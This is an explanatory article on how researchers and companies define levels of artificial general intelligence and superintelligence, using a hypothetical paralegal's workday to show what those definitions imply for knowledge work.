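# Levels of artificial general intelligence and what they mean for knowledge work

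## What AGI and knowledge work mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a human across most mental tasks. The definition is loose because people disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify, and some think AI companies have already built one. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has said "I think we've achieved AGI". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2025 that AGI is "not a super useful term". Both remarks appear in CBS News' October 2026 glossary, *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*.

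Much of the interest in AGI comes from its consequences for knowledge work, which is work that uses and produces information, such as law, accounting, administration, software and analysis. A system that matched people at most mental tasks could presumably do a good deal of what office workers do. How much depends on the threshold used to define AGI and on what office jobs consist of.

### Where the term came from

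The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud feared that self-replicating machines and automated armies would upset the balance between states. He used the term for AI systems that would match or outdo the brain in complexity and speed, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could fill in for a person in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He defined them largely by the work they could take over from people, such as running a factory, flying an aeroplane or analysing intelligence data.

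Hardly anyone in AI noticed the paper. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI lab DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), independently came up with the same term. His former employer Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad abilities and thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for alternatives and that Legg's suggestion was the best. Goertzel rejected "strong AI" partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a different idea, that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

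Goertzel dates the exchange to "2002 or so" and the book to 2005, whereas *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, gives 2001 and 2007. The paper also reproduces the book's definition, which describes systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. The definition doesn't mention work or compare the systems with people.

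In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Legg said that he had thought of AGI as a field of study. Then people online began to ask when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a kind of machine, which needed a definition that nobody had settled.

Some people have since defined AGI by the economic growth or social upheaval they expect from it, while Legg defines it as an agent that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. He calls this "minimal AGI", and uses "full AGI" for one that covers the whole range of human thought. Others now use the word for what earlier researchers called artificial superintelligence (ASI), a general system that exceeds humans at virtually all tasks, or for a conscious machine, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026).

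Part of the confusion comes from conflating performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) with generality (the range of tasks it does that well). A pocket calculator has superhuman performance but almost no generality. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, the technology behind ChatGPT) wrote clumsily but would attempt almost any task, and Agüera y Arcas argues that they were already AGI. They do not meet Legg's definition, which excludes any system that still fails at some mental task almost anyone can do, however many other tasks it can attempt.

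### Knowledge work and Legg's laptop rule

In the same interview, Legg gave a rule of thumb for deciding which jobs AI could enter. If a person can do a job over the internet with an ordinary laptop, using its screen, keyboard, camera, speaker and microphone, then "it's probably very much cognitive work", and advanced AI will be able to operate there "to some extent". Work that a person can do entirely through a computer can be called keyboard work.

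Legg qualified his remark with the words "to some extent", so it was weaker than the version reported by the news site Storyboard18. The site called it "the laptop rule" and wrote that such jobs are "more likely to be replicated by advanced AI systems". Legg did not say how much of the work would be affected or when, and he named influencers as an exception. They can work from a laptop, but their followers value the particular person behind the posts, and an AI system would not be that person even if it produced equally good posts.

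He also expected AI to affect some fields sooner than others. He thought software would be affected early, and that a company that once needed 100 engineers might need 20 with good AI tools, though he offered those numbers as an illustration and had not measured them. He expected plumbers to be affected later. Even once robots can do the work, he thought, it will take quite a while for them to become price-competitive with a human plumber, so plumbers are protected only in the short to medium term.

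Work that can be done entirely on a laptop is probably mental work, but plenty of mental work can't be done that way. For example, a lawyer who cross-examines a witness in a courtroom is doing knowledge work, and being in the courtroom is part of the work.

### A task and a job

Legg's rule applies to jobs that a person can do entirely on a laptop, but many office jobs can only partly be done that way. A hypothetical paralegal (someone who does legal support work under a lawyer's supervision) at a small firm that handles property disputes might spend her eight-hour day as follows.

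| Task | Hours | Can she do it with only a laptop? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the emails the other side has handed over and mark the relevant ones | 2 | Yes |
| Draft a witness statement from a recorded call | 1.5 | Yes |
| Check the case citations in a lawyer's brief | 1 | Yes |
| Talk by video to an anxious client | 0.5 | Yes, though the client may want a human being |
| Visit an elderly witness who will not use video | 1.5 | No |
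| Take a signed original to the court office | 1 | No |
| Set out paper binders in the hearing room | 0.5 | No |

Five of her eight hours are keyboard work. Because the other three are spent away from the keyboard, her job as a whole does not count as keyboard work on a strict reading of the rule.

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable end, such as marking a set of emails. A job is a collection of tasks plus responsibility for them. An AI system could do every keyboard task in the table well and still not be doing the paralegal's job, because she also decides what to do first, notices when an email contradicts what the witness told her in the kitchen, and answers to the lawyer when something goes wrong.

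Results on tasks do not translate directly into numbers of jobs. Suppose a firm employs eight paralegals who each spend five hours of an eight-hour day at the keyboard, and an AI system takes over all of that keyboard work. The remaining work takes 24 hours a day, enough for three people. If somebody has to spend two hours a day checking the AI's output for each paralegal, the total rises to 40 hours, enough for five. The firm could then let three people go, or keep all eight and take on more cases, and the system's test scores are not enough to predict which.

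Jobs also take time to learn. Legg said on the Google DeepMind podcast that nobody expects new employees to know everything when they start, only to learn it. In December 2025, he listed learning new skills over an extended period as one of AI systems' weaknesses. A test that gives one task at a time, with complete instructions, doesn't measure this kind of learning.

### A model and the system around it

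A model is a trained program that takes in text, and often images, and produces an answer. People usually use a model through a harness, the software around it that supplies standing instructions, tools such as web search, and a memory of earlier steps. The model and harness together make up the system. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. Unlike ordinary chatbots, agents can complete several steps without the user's input at each one, as CBS News explains.

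The paralegal's citation check shows how much the harness can affect the quality of the same model's work. A model on its own relies on what it learned in training, and may accept a case that does not exist because the name sounds right. If the model is connected to a legal database, it can look the case up. If it also runs as an agent, it can open the brief, pull out forty citations, look up each one and list the errors.

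This makes it unclear whether a test score describes the model alone or the whole system, including its tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because companies often do not disclose its components, the components may not be separable, and people use the system as a whole. They concede that this has an odd result, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. It can also turn a test of memory for historical events into a test of searching, if the system can search the internet. At a minimum, they recommend giving human participants the same tools.

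A system's score can depend on the tools it is given. This is not much of a problem for questions about office work, since paralegals use databases too and no employer would test one without a computer. It is a bigger problem for claims about general intelligence, because a high score may depend heavily on how well engineers built the harness for that one test.

### Comparing a system with people

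A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, so that researchers can compare different systems. A score of 70%, for example, means little unless we know how people do on the same tasks. Researchers therefore give the tasks to a sample of people and work out the system's percentile, which is the percentage of them it outperforms. A system at the 50th percentile does better than half the sample, and one at the 99th does better than almost everybody in it.

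A system's rating can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because they want to measure general mental ability. Suppose a system sorts relevant emails from irrelevant ones at the 95th percentile of such adults, but only at the 40th percentile of working paralegals (the numbers are invented). A claim that the system is at "human level" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the comparison group.

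A percentile also only ranks a system against people. If most paralegals miss a third of the relevant emails, a system can beat most of them and still miss far too many for a lawyer to rely on it. One run may not be enough to rank the system, since Burnell and colleagues note that a system can produce wildly different results when asked to do the same task repeatedly, particularly when the task has many steps. They do not think tests of mental ability can replace trying a system on the actual workflow before an organisation relies on it.

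### What a system can do and what people let it do

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic, a large American AI company, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and, through a security product, to its Enterprise customers. When one of those safeguards blocks a Fable user's request, the refusal reflects Anthropic's policy and shows very little about what the model can do.

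Capability is what a system can do when it is set up well and allowed to try. Deployment is what people use it for, and many people besides the developer have a say in that. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese weekly news round-up, reported that OpenAI's newest models reached business and education customers only once each customer's administrators had switched them on. In the paralegal's firm, a client may forbid the lawyers to upload confidential documents. The firm may also let an agent mark the emails but require her to look at every one, which limits the agent's autonomy (how far it works without a person directing or checking it) but not its capability.

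The distinction between what AI can do and how much people use it affects how to interpret almost any evidence about AI and office work. A company that reports little use of AI may have tried it and found it inadequate, or may never have allowed it. A high test score doesn't show whether anyone will give the work to AI.

### The leading systems in late November 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new top models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin, which took the dates from the companies' announcements. FORSMILE gives the same date for OpenAI's release.

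| Company | System | Release (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (for the hardest tasks) and GPT-6.2 Sol (for everyday work) | 17 November |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | October |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | 10, 12 and 18 November |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November |

These are names of models, and one model can be part of several systems. Customers can use GPT-6.2 Astra through ChatGPT Work, through Codex (OpenAI's coding product) or directly from their own software, with a different harness in each case.

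Which model is best depends on the test and on who ran it. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, at 5% of the cost. FORSMILE points out that the two models have the same price per unit of text, so the saving would have to come from the amount of text each one used or from the test conditions, which OpenAI chose. In Anthropic's own results on another benchmark, AutomationBench, Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%.

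The list will soon be out of date. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026, 12 of them released between 7 October and 18 November (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026). None of the systems in the table was on general sale before October, so most published studies of workers and firms are about earlier systems.

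## Google DeepMind's levels, from minimal AGI to superintelligence

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to define AGI in a way that will outlast any particular model, by grading systems against people. They published a grid of performance levels in 2023 and, in 2026, a definition of a superintelligence that would outperform whole organisations of experts. Shane Legg, a co-author of both, described a simpler ladder of his own on the company's podcast in December 2025. These three schemes each compare AI with a different group of people, so a system could count as AGI by one and fall short by another.

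### Six principles for a definition

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) examined nine attempts to define AGI or something close to it, and drew from them six principles that they thought any definition should follow. They circulated a first version in 2023 and revised the paper in September 2025.

Morris and colleagues wanted to define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of what goes on inside it. They therefore rejected Searle's idea of a machine that really has a mind, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, and Gubrud's comparison with the brain, because today's language models succeed without learning the way people do. They also rejected the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Language models already pass some versions of it, and in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool.

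Morris and colleagues also wanted a definition to cover both generality and performance. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig treated generality as the key property when they argued in 2023 that leading language models such as GPT-4 were already AGI. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth is essential, but they don't think a model performs well enough if it can attempt mathematics or code without being reliably right.

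Morris and colleagues count only mental tasks. Robots lag behind software, and the ability to do physical work would make a system more general, but they don't require it. Being unable to make the paralegal's visit to the elderly witness would therefore not count against a system. They do require metacognition, meaning abilities such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. No developer can prepare a system in advance for every use, so a general system has to be able to learn.

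A system that could do the work qualifies even if it isn't allowed to. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition based on how much labour AI has replaced would depend on legal, ethical and social obstacles unrelated to the technology. They also want tests to use tasks that people value in real life, a property psychologists call ecological validity, and they warn that the tests that are easiest to mark may lack it. Lastly, they prefer to define a series of levels, modelled on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of driving automation, rather than a single threshold.

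Two of these principles are hard to combine. Morris and colleagues want tests to approximate performance in real use, but they also say that real use should not matter. They rated OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" for what it could produce, but noted that most people can't write instructions good enough to get its best work, so in practice it might be only "Competent". Testers could satisfy both principles by having ordinary users try the system in a laboratory, but the score would then depend on the users as well as the system.

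### The grid

The grid's rows are levels of performance, and its columns are narrow and general systems. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. Morris and colleagues placed well-known systems in the cells as examples.

| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow examples | General examples |
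| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
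| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be ASI) |

The ratings of general systems cover models from 2023. Morris and colleagues called all the placements approximate because there was no standard set of tasks for testing. They later renamed Level 4, which earlier papers call "Virtuoso".

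Above Level 1, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill being tested. To rate a system's English writing, for example, testers would compare it with people who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison group would be paralegals for citation checking, programmers for coding and translators for translation.

This makes "Competent AGI" a much higher bar than it sounds. Half of all skilled people reach the 50th percentile in their own speciality, but nobody reaches it in most specialities. If the list of tasks contains many specialised skills, a Competent AGI would be as good as the median professional in most fields, from law to accounting, which no human has ever been.

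Morris and colleagues didn't always stick to their own comparison group. They justified DALL-E 2's Expert rating by saying that its pictures were better than most people could draw, but under their own rule they should have compared it with people who can draw.

Level 5 has no upper limit. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, qualifies as a narrow Level 5 system because it outperforms the world's top scientists at that one task. A general Level 5 system might also have abilities that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Percentiles can't measure these abilities because there are no humans to rank the system against.

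### How many tasks are "most"?

A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's percentile on most mental tasks, though it may do far better on some. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall.

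Much depends on the word "most". Suppose testers give a system ten tasks and compare its work with that of people who have the relevant skill.

| Task | Percentile |
| --- | --- |
| Summarise a long report | 99 |
| Translate a business letter | 95 |
| Write a short program | 92 |
| Answer questions about a contract | 90 |
| Draft a letter turning down a supplier | 85 |
| Build a budget spreadsheet | 70 |
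| Plan a project for six people | 60 |
| Check a set of accounts for errors | 55 |
| Learn a firm's filing rules over a month | 30 |
| Find one item in a cluttered photograph | 10 |

The system reaches the 50th percentile on eight of the ten tasks. If "most" means more than half, it is a Competent AGI. If "most" means at least 90%, it would need nine tasks, so it is only an Emerging AGI. It isn't an Expert AGI under either rule, since it reaches the 90th percentile on only four tasks.

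The rule in effect picks one score from the sorted list. If a system must pass six tasks out of ten, its rating depends on its sixth-best score, which is 70 here. For eight out of ten the score is 55, and for nine out of ten it is 30. The same system can therefore rate well above the middle of the skilled population or well below it, depending on how many tasks it must pass. Its average percentile, 68.6, would not show the two weak tasks.

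Morris and colleagues did not yet set the required share of tasks, and mentioned 90% only as an example. They expected it to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, because people's abilities are also uneven and they still count as generally intelligent. If they are right, the invented system probably isn't a Competent AGI, even though it beats most skilled people at most of the tasks.

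The result also depends on how the testers divide up the tasks. If they split each of the two weak tasks into five smaller ones, the system passes eight out of eighteen, or 44%, which is less than a majority. Morris and colleagues also ask whether some tasks should be compulsory. If learning new skills were one of them, the invented system would fail no matter how many other tasks it passed, because it learns the filing rules worse than most people do.

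They wanted a "living" benchmark, to which testers would keep adding tasks, but didn't propose one. They thought it should include open-ended work, even though such work is hard to mark. They also left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. Other researchers at the company have since started work on a benchmark. Burnell and colleagues propose to measure ten mental faculties separately and report a profile of strengths and weaknesses.

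### Between narrow and general

The grid grades performance in six steps but generality in only two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the paper by Morris and colleagues influential and a valuable starting point, but object that generality comes in degrees. They argue that nobody can reasonably forecast a system's impact without knowing how narrow or general it is. They suggest replacing the two columns with five grades of generality, plus a zero for systems that can't do anything in any domain.

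| Grade | What the system can do | Their example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that call on different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human mental domains | None |
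| G.5 | The entire range of human mental tasks | None |

This matters for office work because much of it falls between the narrow and general columns. One system might do all of a law firm's keyboard work and nothing else, while another might also do accounting, software and administration but be very bad at music and poetry. The grid would have to class each as either narrow, like the calculator, or general, like ChatGPT. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could rate them G.2 and G.3, and an employer would care about the difference.

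Their grades don't specify how good a system has to be, because "mastery" and "operate successfully" have no percentile attached. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that Claude pursues more complex goals and can act through other software. G.4 requires a majority of domains, which is as unclear as "most tasks" because nobody has agreed on a list of domains.

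The objection is also a little unfair to Morris and colleagues, who define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. That range can be large or small, and they could report it as a number, such as eight tasks out of ten at the 50th percentile, without adding any grades. But they have not decided which tasks to count.

Some commentary confuses the two scales, performance and generality. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Competent and Expert as higher levels of "generality", when they are levels of performance. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, repeats the objection that the grid treats generality as a binary property, but also lists the grid's five performance levels as "gradations of generality".

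### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale from capability because a highly capable system doesn't have to work alone. They point out that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, learners will still need ordinary cars to practise in and some people will drive for pleasure. The scale has six steps, which describe how a person and a system share the work. Higher capability "unlocks" the higher steps, but designers and users choose which step to use.

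The office examples in this table are based on the paralegal's job. The last column gives the levels at which Morris and colleagues thought each step would probably become workable.

| Step | Who does what | In the paralegal's office | Likely to need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | She reads the emails herself | Nothing |
| 1: Tool | The person is in full control and automates small chores | A grammar checker corrects her draft | Competent Narrow AI |
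| 2: Consultant | The AI does something substantial when a person asks | A chatbot summarises the emails at her request | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and settle the goals together | She and the system plan and draft the witness statement | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does parts | The system runs the document review and asks her to phone a witness | Expert AGI |
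| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | The system handles the whole file and consults her when it needs to | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

A narrow system needs a higher level than a general one to reach the same step. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the uneven abilities of general systems. A chatbot that is Emerging overall may be Competent or even Expert at summarising documents, which is enough for someone to consult it about them.

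The top step's name, "agent," is confusing because an agent in the ordinary sense may stop for approval at every action. As Lassiter and Bent note, most AI systems people call agents are not fully autonomous, so they would be well below step 5.

Lassiter and Bent compare several other autonomy scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the autonomy scale for cars and ask how many tasks a system can do without supervision. Feng and colleagues instead describe the user's role, from "operator" up to "observer", and argue that designers can set a system's autonomy independently of its capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings show that a more general system isn't always more autonomous. They give a self-driving car 4 out of 5 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 and 3.

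Morris and colleagues say little about jobs, and only in their discussion of risk. They expect job displacement to become a serious risk at Expert AGI, as machines become able to substitute for human labour in more industries, and they list "mass labor displacement" as an example of the risks at autonomy step 4. They give no measurements to support these predictions. The predictions do imply that they don't expect office jobs to disappear on a large scale at Competent AGI, although they say that level may bring rapid social change.

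### Legg's ladder and his test

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has his own scale, which goes from minimal AGI through full AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Minimal AGI can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Full AGI would also have to manage exceptional feats, such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. The Decoder reports that Legg sees a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 (*Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*).

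Video Highlight's summary of the interview, *The arrival of AGI*, says Legg chose his bar for minimal AGI to avoid a standard that was too high or too low. He had set the same bar in an earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, where he added that an AGI could do "possibly more".

Legg's definition uses people in general as its standard, while the grid uses "skilled adults." A system can therefore meet Legg's definition with abilities most people have, such as following a conversation, finding an object in a photograph or learning a simple card game. It does not need professional abilities that most people lack, such as checking a legal citation. But it must have all of the ordinary abilities, whereas the grid requires only "most" tasks.

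A system can therefore meet either bar without meeting the other. The invented system with ten scores is a Competent AGI under a simple majority, but it isn't a minimal AGI because it can't find an item in a cluttered photograph, which almost anybody can do. Now suppose a system can do everything an ordinary adult can, including learning on the job, but performs only at the 30th percentile of lawyers, accountants and programmers. It meets Legg's bar but fails the Competent one if the list of tasks includes enough professional work. An employer might think of it as a new recruit who could learn the paralegal's job but would be bad at it for a while.

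Morris and colleagues mix the two baselines themselves. They write that finding tasks that people can typically do but a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at some level. On that test, a single ordinary failing might disqualify a system that had passed 95% of a benchmark. To avoid this, they assume that once a system has passed most of a good benchmark, including new tasks that testers add, any remaining failures will be too specialised or odd to matter. That hasn't been true of language models, which have passed difficult professional tests and then failed at things most people find easy.

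Legg's test for minimal AGI addresses this problem. The system must first pass a comprehensive set of the mental tasks that people typically do. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then search for something it can't do. If they haven't found a weak point after months, the system has reached minimal AGI. Legg had described the same idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that no single test could show that a system is AGI and that he would want people to take an "adversarial approach" once a system had passed the initial tests.

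The search is included because no fixed set of tests is long enough. Developers also learn what is in a test and can train for it, so a system that scores high may not do as well on other tasks.

A search can find nothing even when gaps exist. Suppose a system fails one in 1,000 of the tasks that people typically manage, and the teams try 10,000 of them at random. They should find about ten failures, and their chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000. If the system fails only one task in 100,000, they have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Real teams would do better because they would choose where to look, and access to the system's inner workings should help them. Still, the test is much better at ruling out common gaps than rare ones.

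Legg has not said how many people should search for weak points, or how often a system must fail at a task before the failure counts as one. People make mistakes on easy tasks too, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a system never misread a photograph. The searchers would need to know how often people misread the same photograph.

### Superintelligence and the experts of 2010

Percentiles stop at the best individual human, so they can't describe systems beyond that point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is about what happens after AGI, so it needed a definition of superintelligence that didn't depend on ranking individuals.

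They informally define AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, with median human performance on most mental tasks, and they equate this with Competent AGI. The match is loose, since Competent AGI compares a system with skilled adults, and no one person matches the median skilled adult in most fields. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

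Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks people care about. Morris and colleagues only require a superintelligence to outperform every individual. Genewein and colleagues chose the higher bar partly because an ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and they didn't want to argue about whether that is one system or many. They compare the ASI with the best result the human group could hypothetically achieve, whether that comes from a team of the ideal size or, on tasks where more people don't help, from its best individual.

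Groups of people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on human performance keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. To avoid this, Genewein and colleagues limit the humans in the comparison to the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. They require an ASI to at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work under that limit for ten years on a single problem, and to be at least ten times as fast.

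A group of 20,000 members would put 200,000 years of expert work into the problem, and the ASI must do better within a year. Genewein and colleagues compare such a group to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. They think even a group that size couldn't take the shortcut of building an ASI in ten years with the technology of 2010.

Nobody can run this contest. An observer could only compare the system's results with the past results of a research field or large company, none of which was ever perfectly coordinated or devoted to one problem. The bar shows roughly how far ASI is meant to exceed AGI, but it can't be used as a test.

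Genewein and colleagues leave a large gap between AGI and ASI. They say a system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks, without exceeding them, would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence, but they don't name this stage because they don't need it for their argument. This stage matters more for office work than ASI does, because such a system could do most of a law firm's keyboard work as well as the firm's best people while still being far from outperforming tens of thousands of experts.

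They also considered another definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. A chess program that plays no better with a grandmaster's advice than without it meets this condition for chess.

Genewein and colleagues give two reasons for not using it. It sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one, since people who use AI tools may go on adding something useful until AI is far into the superhuman range. They also think it encourages the common mistake of assuming that people would be obsolete once a system performed equally well with and without them. Even if people could no longer add any mental work to a powerful ASI, they would still have to use it to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. In the paralegal's firm, a system might prepare a property dispute better than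 any lawyer could, with or without human help, but the client would still have to decide whether to sue her neighbour.

### The Legg-Hutter score

Genewein and colleagues set no exact threshold for AGI or ASI. They justify this with a measure on which intelligence varies continuously, from very simple programs up to a theoretical maximum. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) built this measure from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

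They didn't want a scale like IQ, which ranks a person within a population. Some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others, and the population of machines changes all the time. They wanted an absolute number, and the formula for it is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| π | The agent. Given everything that has happened so far, it yields a probability for each possible next action |
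| μ | An environment, such as a game or a job. Given the history, it yields a probability for each possible next observation and reward |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity |
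| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's score (the letter is a Greek capital upsilon) |

The reward stands in for a goal. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads a quarter of the time. To keep the total reward at or below 1, the prize for a correct guess can be a half in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on. Always guessing one head then gives an agent a V of 0.5, and always guessing none gives it a V of 0.25.

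They cap the total reward to avoid having to choose how much the future matters. The usual method is to shrink future rewards at a fixed rate. If each reward is worth 95% of the one before it, the agent effectively plans about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need more. Any other fixed rate also limits how far ahead the agent plans, so it would still be too short for some tasks.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all be weighted equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that favours simple explanations will do well in simple environments, which count more towards its score.

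A toy case with three environments and two agents shows the effect. The numbers are invented, and real environments would need far longer programs.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's V | Agent B's V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores about 0.119 and agent B about 0.104. B is far better in two of the three environments, but A scores higher because it is better in the simplest one.

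Nobody can compute the score of a real system. One reason is that there are infinitely many environments, but the deeper difficulty is K. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could compute the K of any object. A slightly longer program, perhaps 11,000 bits, could use it to search for the first object with a K above one million and print that object. The second program would then be a complete description of an object that supposedly has no description shorter than a million bits. That is a contradiction, so no program can compute K. It's possible to find short descriptions of an environment, but there is no general method for showing that a given description is the shortest.

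The agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's theoretical AIXI, is incomputable too. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms get closer to AIXI as they get more computing power, but the simplest versions would need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. They treat AIXI as the upper end of the scale, which real systems can approach but never reach.

Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. It supports their view that intelligence has no natural stopping point at the human level, but it can't show where a person or a current model would fall on the scale. It also applies to algorithms that learn over a lifetime, so it wouldn't suit a model that has already finished training, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. A smooth scale doesn't mean that progress will be smooth, and they accept that a real system's abilities may be jagged compared with a person's.

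Another difficulty is that the score averages over all the worlds a computer could simulate, and few of those resemble an office. A property dispute, with its emails, witnesses and case law, would take a very long program to describe. Even if that program were only 1,000 bits long, the dispute's weight in the average would be 1 divided by a number with 302 digits. Genewein and colleagues suggest that researchers could limit the set to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would void many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI, while a softer version would only make those tasks more probable than others. Either way, someone would have to decide which tasks people care about. Morris and colleagues left that question open when they declined to write a benchmark.

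## Definitions based on economic value, contracts and law

Percentile scales require someone to decide which tasks matter. Definitions based on economic value treat the tasks people pay for as the ones that matter. OpenAI adopted such a definition in 2018, and for years its rights and Microsoft's depended on whether anyone had built AGI. Legislators and governors have since begun to define terms themselves, with very different results.

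### The charter's wording

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't explain any of these terms, and each has several reasonable readings.

The Argentine news site Infobae points out that the definition has at least two parts, valuable work and autonomy. A chatbot that drafts excellent contracts would not meet the definition if a lawyer requests and checks every draft. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, so they could still give the same chatbot a high rating.

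"Highly" is not defined by a number, and any number would depend on how often the system may fail. Infobae cites METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete alone, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but tasks of only 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. A law firm that needed a 99% success rate would presumably have to give it much shorter tasks.

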